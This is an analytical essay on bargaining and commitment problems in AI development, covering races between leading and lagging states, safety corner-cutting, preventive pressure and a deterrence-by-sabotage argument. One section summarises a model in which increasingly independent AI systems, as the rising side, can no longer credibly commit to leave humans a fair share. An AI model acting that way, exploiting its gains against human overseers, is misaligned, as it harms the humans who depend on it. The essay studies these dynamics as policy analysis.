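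Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), also describes the problem as a limit on promises. The rising side can hand over everything available this year, but it can credibly promise only δ(*T* − *R*₁) more, because nobody will believe that it will later accept less than it can take. If the two together are worth less than *D*₀, the declining side uses its power while it still has it.

B fights only if the shift is fast as well as large. Suppose A's chance climbs from 0.50 to 0.70 in four yearly steps of 0.05 instead of all at once. B then no longer fights, even if A makes all the demands. A gives B 75% of the total in the first year, then 70%, 65% and 60%. After that, B gets the same 10% a year that it would have fought to avoid. Each yearly decline is small enough for A to compensate B out of that year's total.

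The same mechanism appears in research on coups. In a model by Acemoglu and Robinson that Powell discusses, a rich elite can overthrow an elected government without losing much only during an economic crisis. The poor majority wants to prevent a coup by promising low taxes for years. But the elite knows that once the crisis ends, the threat of a coup will disappear and the majority will raise taxes, so it acts during the crisis.

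It is less clear that military power ever shifts fast enough between states. Powell suspects that differences in economic growth are too small to cause wars in this way, although he admits that plausible numbers for such simple models are very hard to find. AI might shift power faster. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that a small American lead could compound into a much larger one. They also think it is not at all clear that AI could give any country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. To gain one, the United States would have to make the expected harm from retaliation tolerable, which is very hard against a nuclear power.

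### The reopened deal

In the running example, the lagging party can wait instead of choosing between a deal and a war. But if the leader wants restraint in return for the benefits, that restraint can itself shift power.

Suppose the leader asks the lagging party to halt its AI programme now and promises in return to deliver benefits next year with a present value of 27.5. Halting the programme lowers the lagging party's fallback next year from 10 to 0, while the leader's is 60. The leader then announces that circumstances have changed and reopens the deal. If there is again 100 to divide, the surplus is 40, and splitting it equally gives the leader 80 and the lagging party 20.

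If the lagging party halts its programme, it gets 20 next year, worth 18 today, whereas keeping the programme and waiting would get it 25, worth 22.5. It therefore refuses to halt, even though the promised 27.5 would have been better than either.

The leader also loses by waiting. It gets 67.5, when a deal that the other side believed in would have given it 72.5. An outsider might reasonably accuse the leader of stalling, since it puts off an agreement while its position improves. But the leader would have preferred to sign such a deal today, even though it gets better terms next year.

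Signing is worth 27.5 to the lagging party if the leader keeps its word and 18 if the leader reopens the deal. If the lagging party puts the chance of reopening below about 53%, it should sign even without complete trust in the leader.

Fearon describes the same difficulty in disputes over strategic territory. In 1939, the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. A main reason was that it feared he would use them to press Finland for more. The Winter War followed, though both sides had clearly wanted to avoid war. An AI programme is like those islands because whoever gives it up also gives up bargaining power.

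Concessions of this kind do not always prevent a deal. Fearon later showed that if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, the states never fight. The side gaining ground asks for a little more each time, and the other side is never badly enough off to resist. They fight only if a single concession shifts the odds sharply. Powell calculates that the shift must be at least 25 percentage points if both sides are very patient and war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over. A lagging party could perhaps switch off its chips a few at a time and collect a payment for each batch. Disbanding a research team gradually would be harder, since the best people may leave as soon as they see what is coming.

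The leader can also make up for a weak promise by giving the lagging party more at the start. In the earlier version, where the deal yields 100 every year and δ is 0.9, waiting is worth 245 to the lagging party, counting all future years. If it signs, halts its programme and expects the leader to cut its share to 20 from next year, those later years are worth 180 to it, so it needs 65 in the first year. The leader still does better by agreeing to this, because it would keep 755 in total, compared with 715 from waiting.

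A large first-year transfer works only if the leader's fallback stays below about 68, which is not far above 60. Without a rival programme to worry about, the leader's fallback might also rise. If it rose to 80, the lagging party would expect only 10 a year in later years, so it would need 155 in the first year, when only 100 is available. Even below the limit, a leader may find it hard to deliver enough in one year if the benefits are things like computing power and access to models.

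### Would reputation, repeated dealings or law hold the leader to its word?

A long future makes agreements easier to enforce, and it can be enough to sustain them when power is stable. Game theorists have shown that if the same situation repeats forever and the players care enough about the future, they can sustain efficient cooperation by threatening to end it. Powell points out that his condition for failure can never hold in such a game, because what each player can guarantee itself stays the same.

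The threat of ending an agreement can stop deterring the leader from cheating as its lead grows and its fallback improves. Suppose the two sides sign the permanent yearly split of 73.5–26.5 from the earlier example, and the lagging party will end the arrangement for good if the leader ever cheats. A leader that cheats can keep all 100 for one year, but gets only its fallback each year after that. Keeping its word is worth 735 to the leader. Cheating is worth 640 if its fallback is 60, so it keeps its word, but 775 if its fallback is 75, so it cheats. The threat stops working at a fallback of about 70.5.

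A leader with a decisive lead would be far beyond that point. If it could get 95 a year on its own, it would rather have no deal than hand over 26.5, so losing the deal would not be a punishment. Powell's limit on promises applies here too, so the leader can credibly promise at most the difference between the total and what it could get alone, however often the two sides meet.

The lagging party may also be unwilling to carry out its threat. After halting its programme it has a fallback of 0, so it might well accept 20 a year from a leader that has just cheated it. Some parties are too weak to punish a cheater. In a model by de Figueiredo, two political parties can each protect their policies by threatening to overturn the other's. A party that rarely wins elections cannot protect its policies this way, because it seldom gets the chance to carry out the threat.

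Fearon gives the extreme case of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would prefer mutual peace to a gunfight. The prospect of future dealings cannot keep the peace between them, because the victim of a successful ambush would be dead and unable to retaliate. Falling behind in AI would not usually eliminate a country, but one that had lost its engineers and could no longer buy advanced chips might be unable to restart a serious programme, which would leave it almost as unable to retaliate.

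The leader may still care what other countries think of it. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive AI advantage to destroy another state's sovereignty. Public promises can constrain a government because breaking them damages it at home and abroad. Political scientists call this damage audience costs. Patell and Guest see two problems with this approach.

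A promise to share later is hard to trust partly because power may shift toward the leader before the promise comes due. The penalty for breaking it has to exceed what even an aggressive government would gain, since otherwise such a government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage. A penalty that looks large now may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. States also usually hold each other to account in later dealings, which works only if the other states can still respond. At home, voters may not want to punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seems to have gained by it.

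Governments also change, so a sincere promise by one is weak evidence of what its successor will do. Elections bring in new officials, and officials who stay may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach. Most theories of costly signals leave this out by treating a state's character as fixed.

The leader gives up much less by sharing benefits than by not exploiting military dominance, so a smaller penalty might be enough to make it keep a promise to share. In the reopened deal, the leader owes benefits that will be worth about 30.5 next year but provides only 20, a saving of 10.5. It would keep its promise if breaking it would damage its reputation by more than 10.5. If its fallback had reached 95, it could reopen the deal and provide only 2.5. The damage would then have to exceed 28, when the leader needed other countries' goodwill less.

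Patell and Guest also give reasons for more optimism. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would abuse it. Promises then only have to improve the rival's odds enough to deter drastic action. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to last until then. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, and suggests that signatories' incentives may depend heavily on this gap. While the lead is that short, reputation and repeated dealings probably still have some force.

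A legal commitment helps if someone stronger than the leader can enforce it. If the leader is a company, a government could in principle make it honour a contract to share its profits. No such authority exists between states, so a treaty depends on reputation and threats of retaliation, as any other promise does.

The terms of a treaty can still reduce the temptation to break it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement between two blocs that would otherwise race for dominance. If either side breaks the agreement, the race starts again. On this view, the agreement is most stable when defecting first adds as little as possible to a side's chance of winning. An agreement that greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe is also more stable, because both sides lose more if it collapses. By this standard, the halt in the running example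 is badly designed, because it removes the leader's only competitor and leaves the leader's own programme running.

### When the AI itself is the rising side

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies the commitment problem to bargaining between humans and AI systems, where the AI systems are the rising side and humans as a whole are the declining side.

The model has two periods. In the first, humans and the AI divide resources while the AI still depends on human labour and infrastructure. Humans then decide whether to halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI. If they halt it, the existing terms continue; otherwise, they have to bargain again with an AI that depends on them less.

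Humans halt the transition if they expect the new terms to be worse for them than the old ones. Halting can leave both sides worse off, because the more capable AI might produce enough for everyone to gain. If the AI could commit in advance to the share it would leave humans, they would halt only when no later division could make both sides better off. Fearon's rising state cannot commit in advance either, although in his model the declining side's only alternative to accepting the rising state's terms is war.

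An AI that cared enough about humans would not need to promise anything. Mohseni represents this concern by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the AI cares only about its own goal and 1 that it cares only about human welfare. One worked example covers a grid of possible conditions in the second period, which differ in how independent the AI has become and how much bargaining power it has:

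| The AI's concern for humans | Conditions under which humans halt and both sides lose |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | none |

Moderate concern makes the problem worse in this example because it gets humans a better deal in the first period, so they have more to protect by halting. The percentages are shares of the grid, not probabilities, and the scale depends on the units in which Mohseni measures the two sides' payoffs. Still, the results suggest that a fairly well-disposed AI could face a serious commitment problem.

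Mohseni is sceptical that law would solve this problem. Rights to own property and make contracts support trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules, and it gains less from trade as it needs humans less. Once breaking the rules benefits it more, a law can bind the AI only if someone enforces it, and humans then depend on whether the enforcer cares about them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. But Mohseni warns that the terms of any such commitment result from bargaining, so humans would do better to settle them while the AI still depends on humans.

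## Why does expected delay make the lagging side race?

A lagging party that cannot get a binding deal today can use the year before the next talks to improve its fallback, which is what it would have without a deal. Next year's terms will depend on next year's fallbacks, so a better one can get it a bigger share. It might build data centres, hire researchers or release a model before finishing the safety tests. *Racing* means spending money or giving up safety to speed up one's own AI development and improve one's position.

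In the running example, next year's fallbacks are 60 for the leader and 10 for the lagging party, and the split is 75–25. Suppose the lagging party can raise its fallback from 10 to 20 by spending 4 now. The split becomes 70–30. With δ at 0.9, the extra 5 is worth 4.5 today, so the lagging party comes out 0.5 ahead. If the leader can buy 10 points at the same price, it has the same choice. The table shows what each side ends up with, valued today and after paying for any spending:

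| Who spends 4 | Leader | Lagging party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.5 | 22.5 | 90 |
| Only the lagging party | 63 | 23 | 86 |
| Only the leader | 68 | 18 | 86 |
| Both | 63.5 | 18.5 | 82 |

Each side does better by spending, whatever the other does. But if both spend, the fallbacks rise to 70 and 20, the split is again 75–25, and they have wasted 4 each, or 8 in total. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The lagging side loses proportionally more, since 4 is about 18% of the 22.5 it expected but only 6% of the leader's 67.5.

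A binding deal today would remove the reward for racing, since next year's fallbacks would no longer affect either side's share. The prospect of a race also raises the joint gain from signing today from 10 to 18, because waiting is worth only 82 to the two sides together if both expect to race. Splitting that gain equally gives 72.5–27.5, the same terms they would have signed without the prospect of a race.

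The terms do change if only one side can race. Suppose the leader is already building as fast as it can. Waiting is then worth 63 to the leader and 23 to the lagging party, and splitting the remaining 14 equally gives 70–30. The lagging party gets 2.5 more than before because it could race, even though it spends nothing.

All of this requires a deal that the leader cannot reopen. A lagging party that expects new terms next year has as much reason to race after signing as before.

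Some of the spending would have been useful anyway, since a data centre built to impress the other side can also serve customers. The 8 is the part spent only on fallbacks that neither side will use. It may also have displaced better spending. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could take resources from safer civilian uses such as medical research.

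### What countries do while a climate deal is delayed

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Copenhagen conference of 2009 both left binding climate commitments to later talks. In *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, Beccherle and Tirole (2011) study what countries do while they wait for a binding agreement.

Without an agreement, a country pollutes too much because others bear part of the damage. Economists knew this already. Beccherle and Tirole add that a country has further reasons to do too little if it expects to negotiate later. Their model has two regions and two periods:

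1. In the first period, each region chooses a policy that affects how cheaply it can cut emissions later, such as how many of its buildings to make pollution-free. The regions do not coordinate.
2. In the second period, they negotiate over emissions and a payment from one to the other. Each gets its fallback plus a share of the surplus, which is larger for the region with more bargaining power.
3. If the talks fail, each region sets its own emissions. A region that did little in the first period finds cuts expensive, so it pollutes more.

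The third step gives a region a reason to hold back in the first period. If that region would pollute heavily without a deal, the other region's fallback is worse, so the other region will pay more for an agreement. The paper calls this the brinkmanship effect. It is strongest when the region has a lot of bargaining power and its neighbour suffers badly from pollution.

A region with little bargaining power has a different reason. A deal would give it little more than its fallback, so it plans as though the talks will fail. Without a deal it would make smaller emissions cuts, so early investment in clean buildings is less useful to it. If each extra tonne of emissions does more damage than the last, a region that commits itself to polluting more also makes further pollution more harmful to everyone, which pushes the other region to cut back if there is no deal.

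These effects all work in the same direction. Beccherle and Tirole prove that delayed talks lead to more pollution *after* the agreement than if the regions had signed at the start, because by the time the regions sign a sensible treaty, they already have the wrong buildings and power stations.

Here is their buildings example with some simple numbers. Suppose the two regions suffer equally from pollution, and the cost of cleaning up one more building rises in proportion to how many a region has already cleaned up in that period. If they would each clean up 20% of their buildings in both periods under an immediate deal, the results are:

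| | First period | Second period | Total cleaned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at the start | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Deal in the second period | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| No deal | 10% | 10% | 20% |

A late deal is still better than none in this case, but when brinkmanship is strong enough, the regions pollute more with a late deal than they would if they had never expected to negotiate.

Beccherle and Tirole also apply the model to pollution permits that a government sells today for use in later years. A region sells these permits early if it expects talks later, but has no reason to if a deal is already in place or if no talks will ever happen. They therefore suggest that countries unable to agree on an ambitious treaty should at least limit such sales.

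An AI race is a fairly close parallel. A lagging party that expects talks about restraint next year has reason to make restraint more damaging to itself now, for example by building its industry and armed forces around its AI programme. It could also use brinkmanship. The split depends on the gap between the two sides' fallbacks, so lowering the leader's fallback by 10 helps the lagging party as much as raising its own by 10. A badly run AI programme that would endanger the leader if the talks failed could therefore improve the lagging party's terms even if it never earned anything.

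Beccherle and Tirole assume the delay in their model rather than deriving it. They suggest several reasons for it, including the lack of a reliable way to measure emissions and a government in one region that opposes any deal. Waiting for that government to lose office can be cheaper than paying it to sign. Because their result doesn't depend on the cause of the delay, a lagging party that expects the talks to take a year has the same reason to race whether the leader is stalling or its officials are just slow.

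### Why a long future can make it worse

The example so far assumes that the deal pays out once. If it instead pays out every year and next year's talks fix the terms permanently, a lasting 10-point improvement in a party's fallback earns that party an extra 5 every year. At a δ of 0.9, that is worth 45 today instead of 4.5. It would be worth 20 to a party with a δ of 0.8 and 95 to one with a δ of 0.95. A party that cares more about the future will therefore spend more on its bargaining position.

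*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of conflict over time. In the model, the waste increases with how much the two sides value the future, how fast their resources could grow, how much they start with and how effective conflict is. The first two seem likely to be high in a contest over AI, where governments expect the technology to shape their economies for decades.

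A lagging side that expects delay races to get better terms, much as patient states in Fearon's war of attrition hold out longer to get them. Fearon's states lose time by holding out, whereas the lagging side spends on strengthening its position.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas took the idea further in 2000. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises their finding that two sides can end up fighting even if neither misjudges the other or lacks information, because an advantage won today also brings benefits later. For example, if two rivals renegotiate every year, each has to keep arming to protect its share in the next round. A victory might end that expense for good, so fighting can look cheaper than an armed peace.

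A benefit-sharing agreement renewed every year would deliver some benefits, but both sides would keep racing to improve next year's terms. A longer agreement would protect them for longer, if they could trust it.

### Cutting corners on safety

Racing costs money. A party can also get ahead by putting less effort into safety, which endangers people outside the talks as well.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state starts with some research capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which reduces its performance in the race by the same amount. The better performer is more likely to win, and the winner then uses the technology. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hits both states.

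A state gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − η if its rival does, where η (eta) measures the *enmity* between them, or how bad it is to lose. Everybody gets 0 if there is a disaster. The model also has a number for how *decisive* the race is. In a highly decisive race, a tiny advantage in performance almost guarantees victory, while in a less decisive one, luck matters more and the weaker state has a real chance.

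The race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, because each state has more reason to sacrifice a little safety when doing so is likely to change who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this in the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans knew much better how to build a bomb. They spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

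Suppose the race is as decisive as possible and both states know each other's capability. The leader's safety level is then the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, the results are:

| Capability gap | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.90 or more | 1 | none |

The leader wins in every row, but a close rival still causes most of the danger, because the leader has to lower its safety standards to stay ahead. When the gap is 0.9 or more, the rival either can't overtake a fully careful leader or can do so only by cutting its own safety level below 0.1. Winning would then be worth less to the rival than the 0.1 it gets by losing safely, so it has no reason to try, and the leader can be careful without being overtaken.

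A reliable promise of benefits to the loser would reduce η. If η fell from 0.9 to 0.45, the chance of disaster at a gap of 0.45 would fall from 50% to zero. Delaying the deal leaves η unchanged while both sides make their safety decisions, and a deal signed after the technology is in use comes too late to change those decisions.

This model also casts some doubt on treating an AI race as preparation for bargaining. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it makes little sense to describe the outcome of such a race as a division of shares, because a new technology could shift power suddenly and enormously. If they are right, a lagging party races mainly to win, and getting better terms is a secondary aim. The fallback calculations above would then matter less for a decisive military technology, though they would still apply to the ordinary economic benefits of AI. A government could easily race both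 to win and to get better terms.

### Secrecy and bluffing

What the states know about each other also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which capabilities are public with races in which each state knows only its own. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close abandon safety to win. Public information is therefore safer except when the race is highly decisive.

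When capabilities are secret, a weak state tends to take more risks than a strong one, because it suspects it is behind but can't tell how far. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this to explain the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would accept they were far behind, stay out of a race and give way to Soviet demands. They believed him enough to start building missiles, but not enough to give way. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000.

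Khrushchev tried to get better terms by exaggerating his fallback. An AI developer can do the same by announcing that a breakthrough is close, with the same risk that the other side will race harder instead of conceding.

A lagging party might also prefer to race in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Kydd, who found that states with a reputation for weakness tend to arm in private to secure better bargaining outcomes. The leader can't respond to an investment it doesn't know about. But a hidden capability improves the terms only once the other side believes it exists, so the lagging party eventually has to show what it has built.

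Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine secrecy in a race between two AI firms, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time. Safety research progresses at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race when the risk is low, but can hold each other to a safe pace without an outside authority when it is high. Either outcome is possible in between. The safe pace is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

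In the version where the firms slow down, the lagging firm still races until it catches up. The leader advances as far ahead of safety research as it is willing to risk, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The lagging firm's racing does no harm in this model, because the danger comes only from the more advanced firm. This assumption is generous, since a lagging developer that skips its safety tests could cause a disaster with a less advanced system.

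### When a laggard takes the bigger risks

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which the laggard can itself cause a disaster. Two states gain technical knowledge over time, at a rate that depends on luck. In each period, a state can deploy the technology, deploy a weaker version that is safer but less likely to win, or wait to understand the technology better. A disaster is worse for both states than losing.

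The lagging side is most dangerous when enmity is high and its inferior technology has a decent chance of working. It may then deploy a version it doesn't fully understand, because it expects to lose if it waits. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it becomes more careful. Under these conditions, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader.

If enmity is lower, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard deploys only if it catches up. A clear leader then makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the finish. A runner far behind accepts defeat, but one only somewhat behind might still win by cutting a corner.

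This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find that close races are the most dangerous. The results differ mostly because the two models treat time differently. In the Emery-Xu model, each state decides once how safe to be, so a close race puts both under the greatest pressure. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues let states wait and learn, so two evenly matched states can each hope to win later with a safer version. A laggard that sees the leader pulling away has less reason to wait. A growing lead with no agreement in sight therefore looks more like the race in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, as long as the laggard still has something worth deploying.

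Safer technology doesn't always help. In one of the draft's examples with fairly low enmity, both states hold back the most powerful versions of their technology while one is still ahead, as long as deploying them carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If safety research brings that risk below about 17%, both states deploy those versions at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster can rise. A leader that offers the lagging party a little safety research instead of a proper agreement could therefore make the race more dangerous.

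The draft assumes that states learn at a fixed rate and pay nothing for research. It therefore covers how recklessly states act but not how much they spend on research, which is an important gap for the question of delay.

### Giving up, or copying instead

A lagging party may decide that racing isn't worth it. Economists who study patent races have long found that firms give up when they fall too far behind. If only the winner gets anything, an expensive effort that raises the chance of winning from 1% to 2% is probably a waste.

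In bargaining, unlike in a winner-take-all race, a party can gain from progress without finishing first. In an equal-surplus split, each point a party adds to its fallback raises its payoff from the deal by half a point, whether it is close behind the leader or far behind. A country with no hope of winning the race may therefore still spend money to improve its terms.

The lagging party will stop racing if improving its fallback costs too much. Suppose the leader can still buy 10 points of fallback for 4, but the lagging party has fewer engineers and worse access to chips, so it would have to pay 6 for the same gain. Only the leader spends, and the split becomes 80–20. The lagging party is better off not joining in, but the leader's spending still leaves it with 18 in today's money instead of the 22.5 it would have had if neither side had raced.

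*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and a moratorium for a frontrunner and a laggard. A country that wins safely gets 1 and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The paper assigns a safety level of 0.85 to a country that races and 1 to one that pauses. We can interpret 0.85 as a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, and assume that the laggard would have a 10% chance of winning if both countries paused. If the loser gets nothing, the laggard gains by racing against a leader that has paused as long as this raises its chance of winning above 12%. If the loser still gets half, racing has to raise it above 29%. A laggard that can count on a decent share therefore needs a much better chance of winning to justify racing.

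Copying is another alternative. Gan models a follower that advances through its own research and by copying the leader's ideas. In an illustrative scenario, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress by copying. The calibration implies that copying closes slightly more than 10% of the capability gap every month.

A burst of extra research is less valuable to a follower that can copy the leader. Suppose the burst puts the follower 10 points ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The smaller gap leaves less to copy, so after a year the follower is only about 3 points ahead of that baseline, ignoring the help that better models give to research. A distant follower can therefore save its money and let the leader pay for the discoveries.

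Copying becomes less useful as the follower gets closer. In Gan's scenario, a follower that starts only six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. So a follower that wants to catch up must eventually pay for its own chips, and a leader that can stop its ideas from leaking may push it to do so earlier.

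### What decides between racing and resignation

The lagging party gains by racing if the improvement in its terms, valued today, is worth more than the improvement costs. The following table shows the most it would pay for 10 extra points of fallback in different situations, with δ at 0.9:

| Situation | Most it would pay today |
|---|---|
| The running example | 4.5 |
| The split moves only half as far as theory predicts | 2.25 |
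| The deal pays out every year and the improvement lasts | 45 |
| It would have copied about 7 of the 10 points anyway | 1.3 |
| Its fallback is an outside option, still worth less than half the deal | 0 |

The second row uses the weaker response that Anbarci and Feltovich found among laboratory bargainers. At that rate, neither side in the running example would spend 4, so there would be no race. In the last row, raising the fallback from 10 to 20 has no effect, because an outside option changes the terms only if it is worth more than what the party would get anyway, which here is 50. AI capability is probably closer to an inside option, so that row is unlikely to apply.

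The lagging party also has to believe that there will be talks. If it expects the leader to walk away once the leader is strong enough, it will judge its AI programme by what the programme will be worth without a deal. It would then keep all 10 points instead of half, so it could justify spending up to 9. A leader that stalls until its rival stops believing in an agreement may provoke more racing than one that postpones a deal everybody still expects.

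The number of lagging parties also matters. Beccherle and Tirole expect a small region to have little bargaining power, so it gains little from brinkmanship but still has reason to prepare for the talks to fail. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed.

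None of these models fully combines bargaining with the risk of disaster, so the effect of a delayed deal on safety is partly guesswork. Stafford and colleagues guess that in races that end when the laggard gives up, effort and corner-cutting are greatest around the point where the laggard is deciding whether to stay in. If they are right, the laggard may race most recklessly shortly before it gives up, so a leader that stalls while its lead grows can't count on its rival to drop out quietly.

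## When does expected delay lead to preventive pressure?

A lagging party that expects worse terms next year can also apply *preventive pressure*, which is action to stop or slow the leader's rise, ranging from trade restrictions to force. In the talks, lowering the leader's fallback helps the lagging party as much as racing to raise its own by the same amount.

In the running example, next year's fallbacks are 60 and 10, and the lagging party gets 25. If it could hold the leader's fallback at 40, it would get 35, and the extra 10 is worth 9 today at a δ of 0.9. If the attempt has a 50% chance of working, it is worth 4.5. The lagging party should try only if it would lose less than 4.5 in total by doing so, including through the leader's response.

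A declining side will apply preventive pressure only if it expects a large loss, has a means of pressure that works now, and can bear the cost. The loss is much larger if the deal pays out every year and next year's talks fix the terms for good. The extra 10 a year is then worth 90 today, and an even chance of success would justify a cost of up to 45. But a leader that has just suffered a setback has little reason to negotiate before it recovers. If it can postpone the talks until then, the lagging party gains some time but may still face the same terms.

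The lagging party may also lose its means of applying pressure. If it supplies something the leader needs, it has leverage only until the leader finds another supplier. If the leader is about to find one, the lagging party has to use its leverage soon or lose it, even if the leader's AI programme is growing slowly.

### From tariffs to force

Trade measures are among the milder forms of preventive pressure. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage lists tariffs, embargoes, visa revocations and limits on financial transactions as penalties for states that break agreed AI safety standards. A declining side could use the same measures without such an agreement, but they reduce its own trade and give the leader a reason to become self-sufficient.

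A coalition can put more pressure on the leader than one country can alone, because the leader has fewer alternatives. But each member would prefer that the others take the losses, so a coalition that cannot share them may break up before the pressure has much effect on the leader.

Covert sabotage, cyberattacks and open military strikes are at the other end. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the think tank RAND, reserves the term "preventive attack" for these in his chapter of the same volume. He expects the response to depend on how destructive the attack is and how clearly the victim can tell who did it. Nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but someone who commits a small act of sabotage might stay hidden. Small attacks usually achieve less, but some require so little that an attacker might try them even with a poor chance of success.

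The leader can apply preventive pressure too. If a rival is catching up, the leader is the declining side, and restricting chip exports is a mild way to slow the rival down.

### Slow shifts

The political scientist Colin Krainin has shown that a slow shift in power can cause war if it goes on for long enough. Fearon's and Powell's conditions for war suggest that only a sudden shift is dangerous, because they depend on the change from one year to the next.

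Suppose, for example, that a rising state's chance of winning a war is 50% today and grows by 5 percentage points a year for eight years, to 90%. War would cost each side a tenth of everything there is to divide, now and in the future. The declining state can get 40% of the total by fighting now. The rising state can get 80% by fighting in eight years, which is worth 68% today if both states have an annual discount factor δ of 0.98. These shares add up to 108%, so no lasting peace can give both states as much as they could get by fighting.

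Comparing only this year with next would miss the problem, because the rising state would get 45% by fighting next year, worth 44% today, and the claims would add up to just 84%. If the states are less patient, with δ at 0.9, the claims never add up to more than about 81%, whichever year the rising state chooses to fight, and this argument no longer rules out peace.

Krainin also finds that a declining state may accept generous concessions for some years, then go to war when they no longer make up for what it is about to lose. A leader that has stalled for two years without provoking anyone therefore can't conclude that a third year is safe. Each new generation of models may widen its lead only a little, but a patient rival will consider how large the lead is likely to become.

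### Hidden shifts

In Krainin's model, the rising state grows stronger regardless of what anyone does. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, also political scientists, study a state that chooses to become stronger, for example by starting a weapons programme. They find that preventive war then requires uncertainty about whether the state has made that choice.

Suppose the leader can start a project that would move next year's split from 60–40 to 75–25. The lagging party would lose 15 next year, equivalent to 13.5 today, but can always stop the project at a loss of 5. If the lagging party can see the project, it will stop it. The leader knows this and doesn't start the project, so no conflict occurs.

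If the lagging party can't see the project, the leader may be tempted to finish it in secret. The lagging party then has to act on suspicion, and it gains by attacking if it thinks the chance that the project exists is above 5/13.5, or 37%. It may therefore attack a leader that has no project. This mistake is more likely when the lagging party loses less by attacking. If it loses only 1.35, a suspicion of just over 10% is enough, and a lagging party with well-founded suspicions of that strength would be wrong nearly nine times in ten. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

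A government only partly controls its country's AI lead. It can decide whether to launch a crash programme, but it has less control over how fast its companies improve their products. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing or how good an unreleased model is. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contribute to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military uses of AI are often indistinguishable. Telling them apart would require inspections so intrusive that they might expose trade secrets and military weaknesses.

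Spying could make up for some of this. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American progress closely, because American projects probably lack the security to keep it out. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, poor security might help keep the peace, since a rival that can see there is no secret project has no reason to act on suspicion. But it could also make conflict more likely if it revealed a lead that the rival had underestimated.

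### The case for deterrence by sabotage

The best-known argument about preventive action in AI assumes that a leader might gain total dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would respond to a bid for such dominance with preventive sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

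Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and reply to its critics. It has roughly five steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons far faster than anyone else, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use this power against them.
3. Once AI systems can do AI research without human help, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion", a small lead could become overwhelming within months or years. The developer might also lose control of the result, so even its allies would have reason to worry.
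4. Frontier AI development is exposed to sabotage, because it relies on large facilities, weak security and a fragile supply chain.
5. Rivals will therefore threaten to sabotage any project that they see as a threat to their survival, and a state that expects this will hesitate to start one.

The second step is the most severe form of the commitment problem, because a leader that no longer feared retaliation could break any agreement it had signed, including one to share the benefits.

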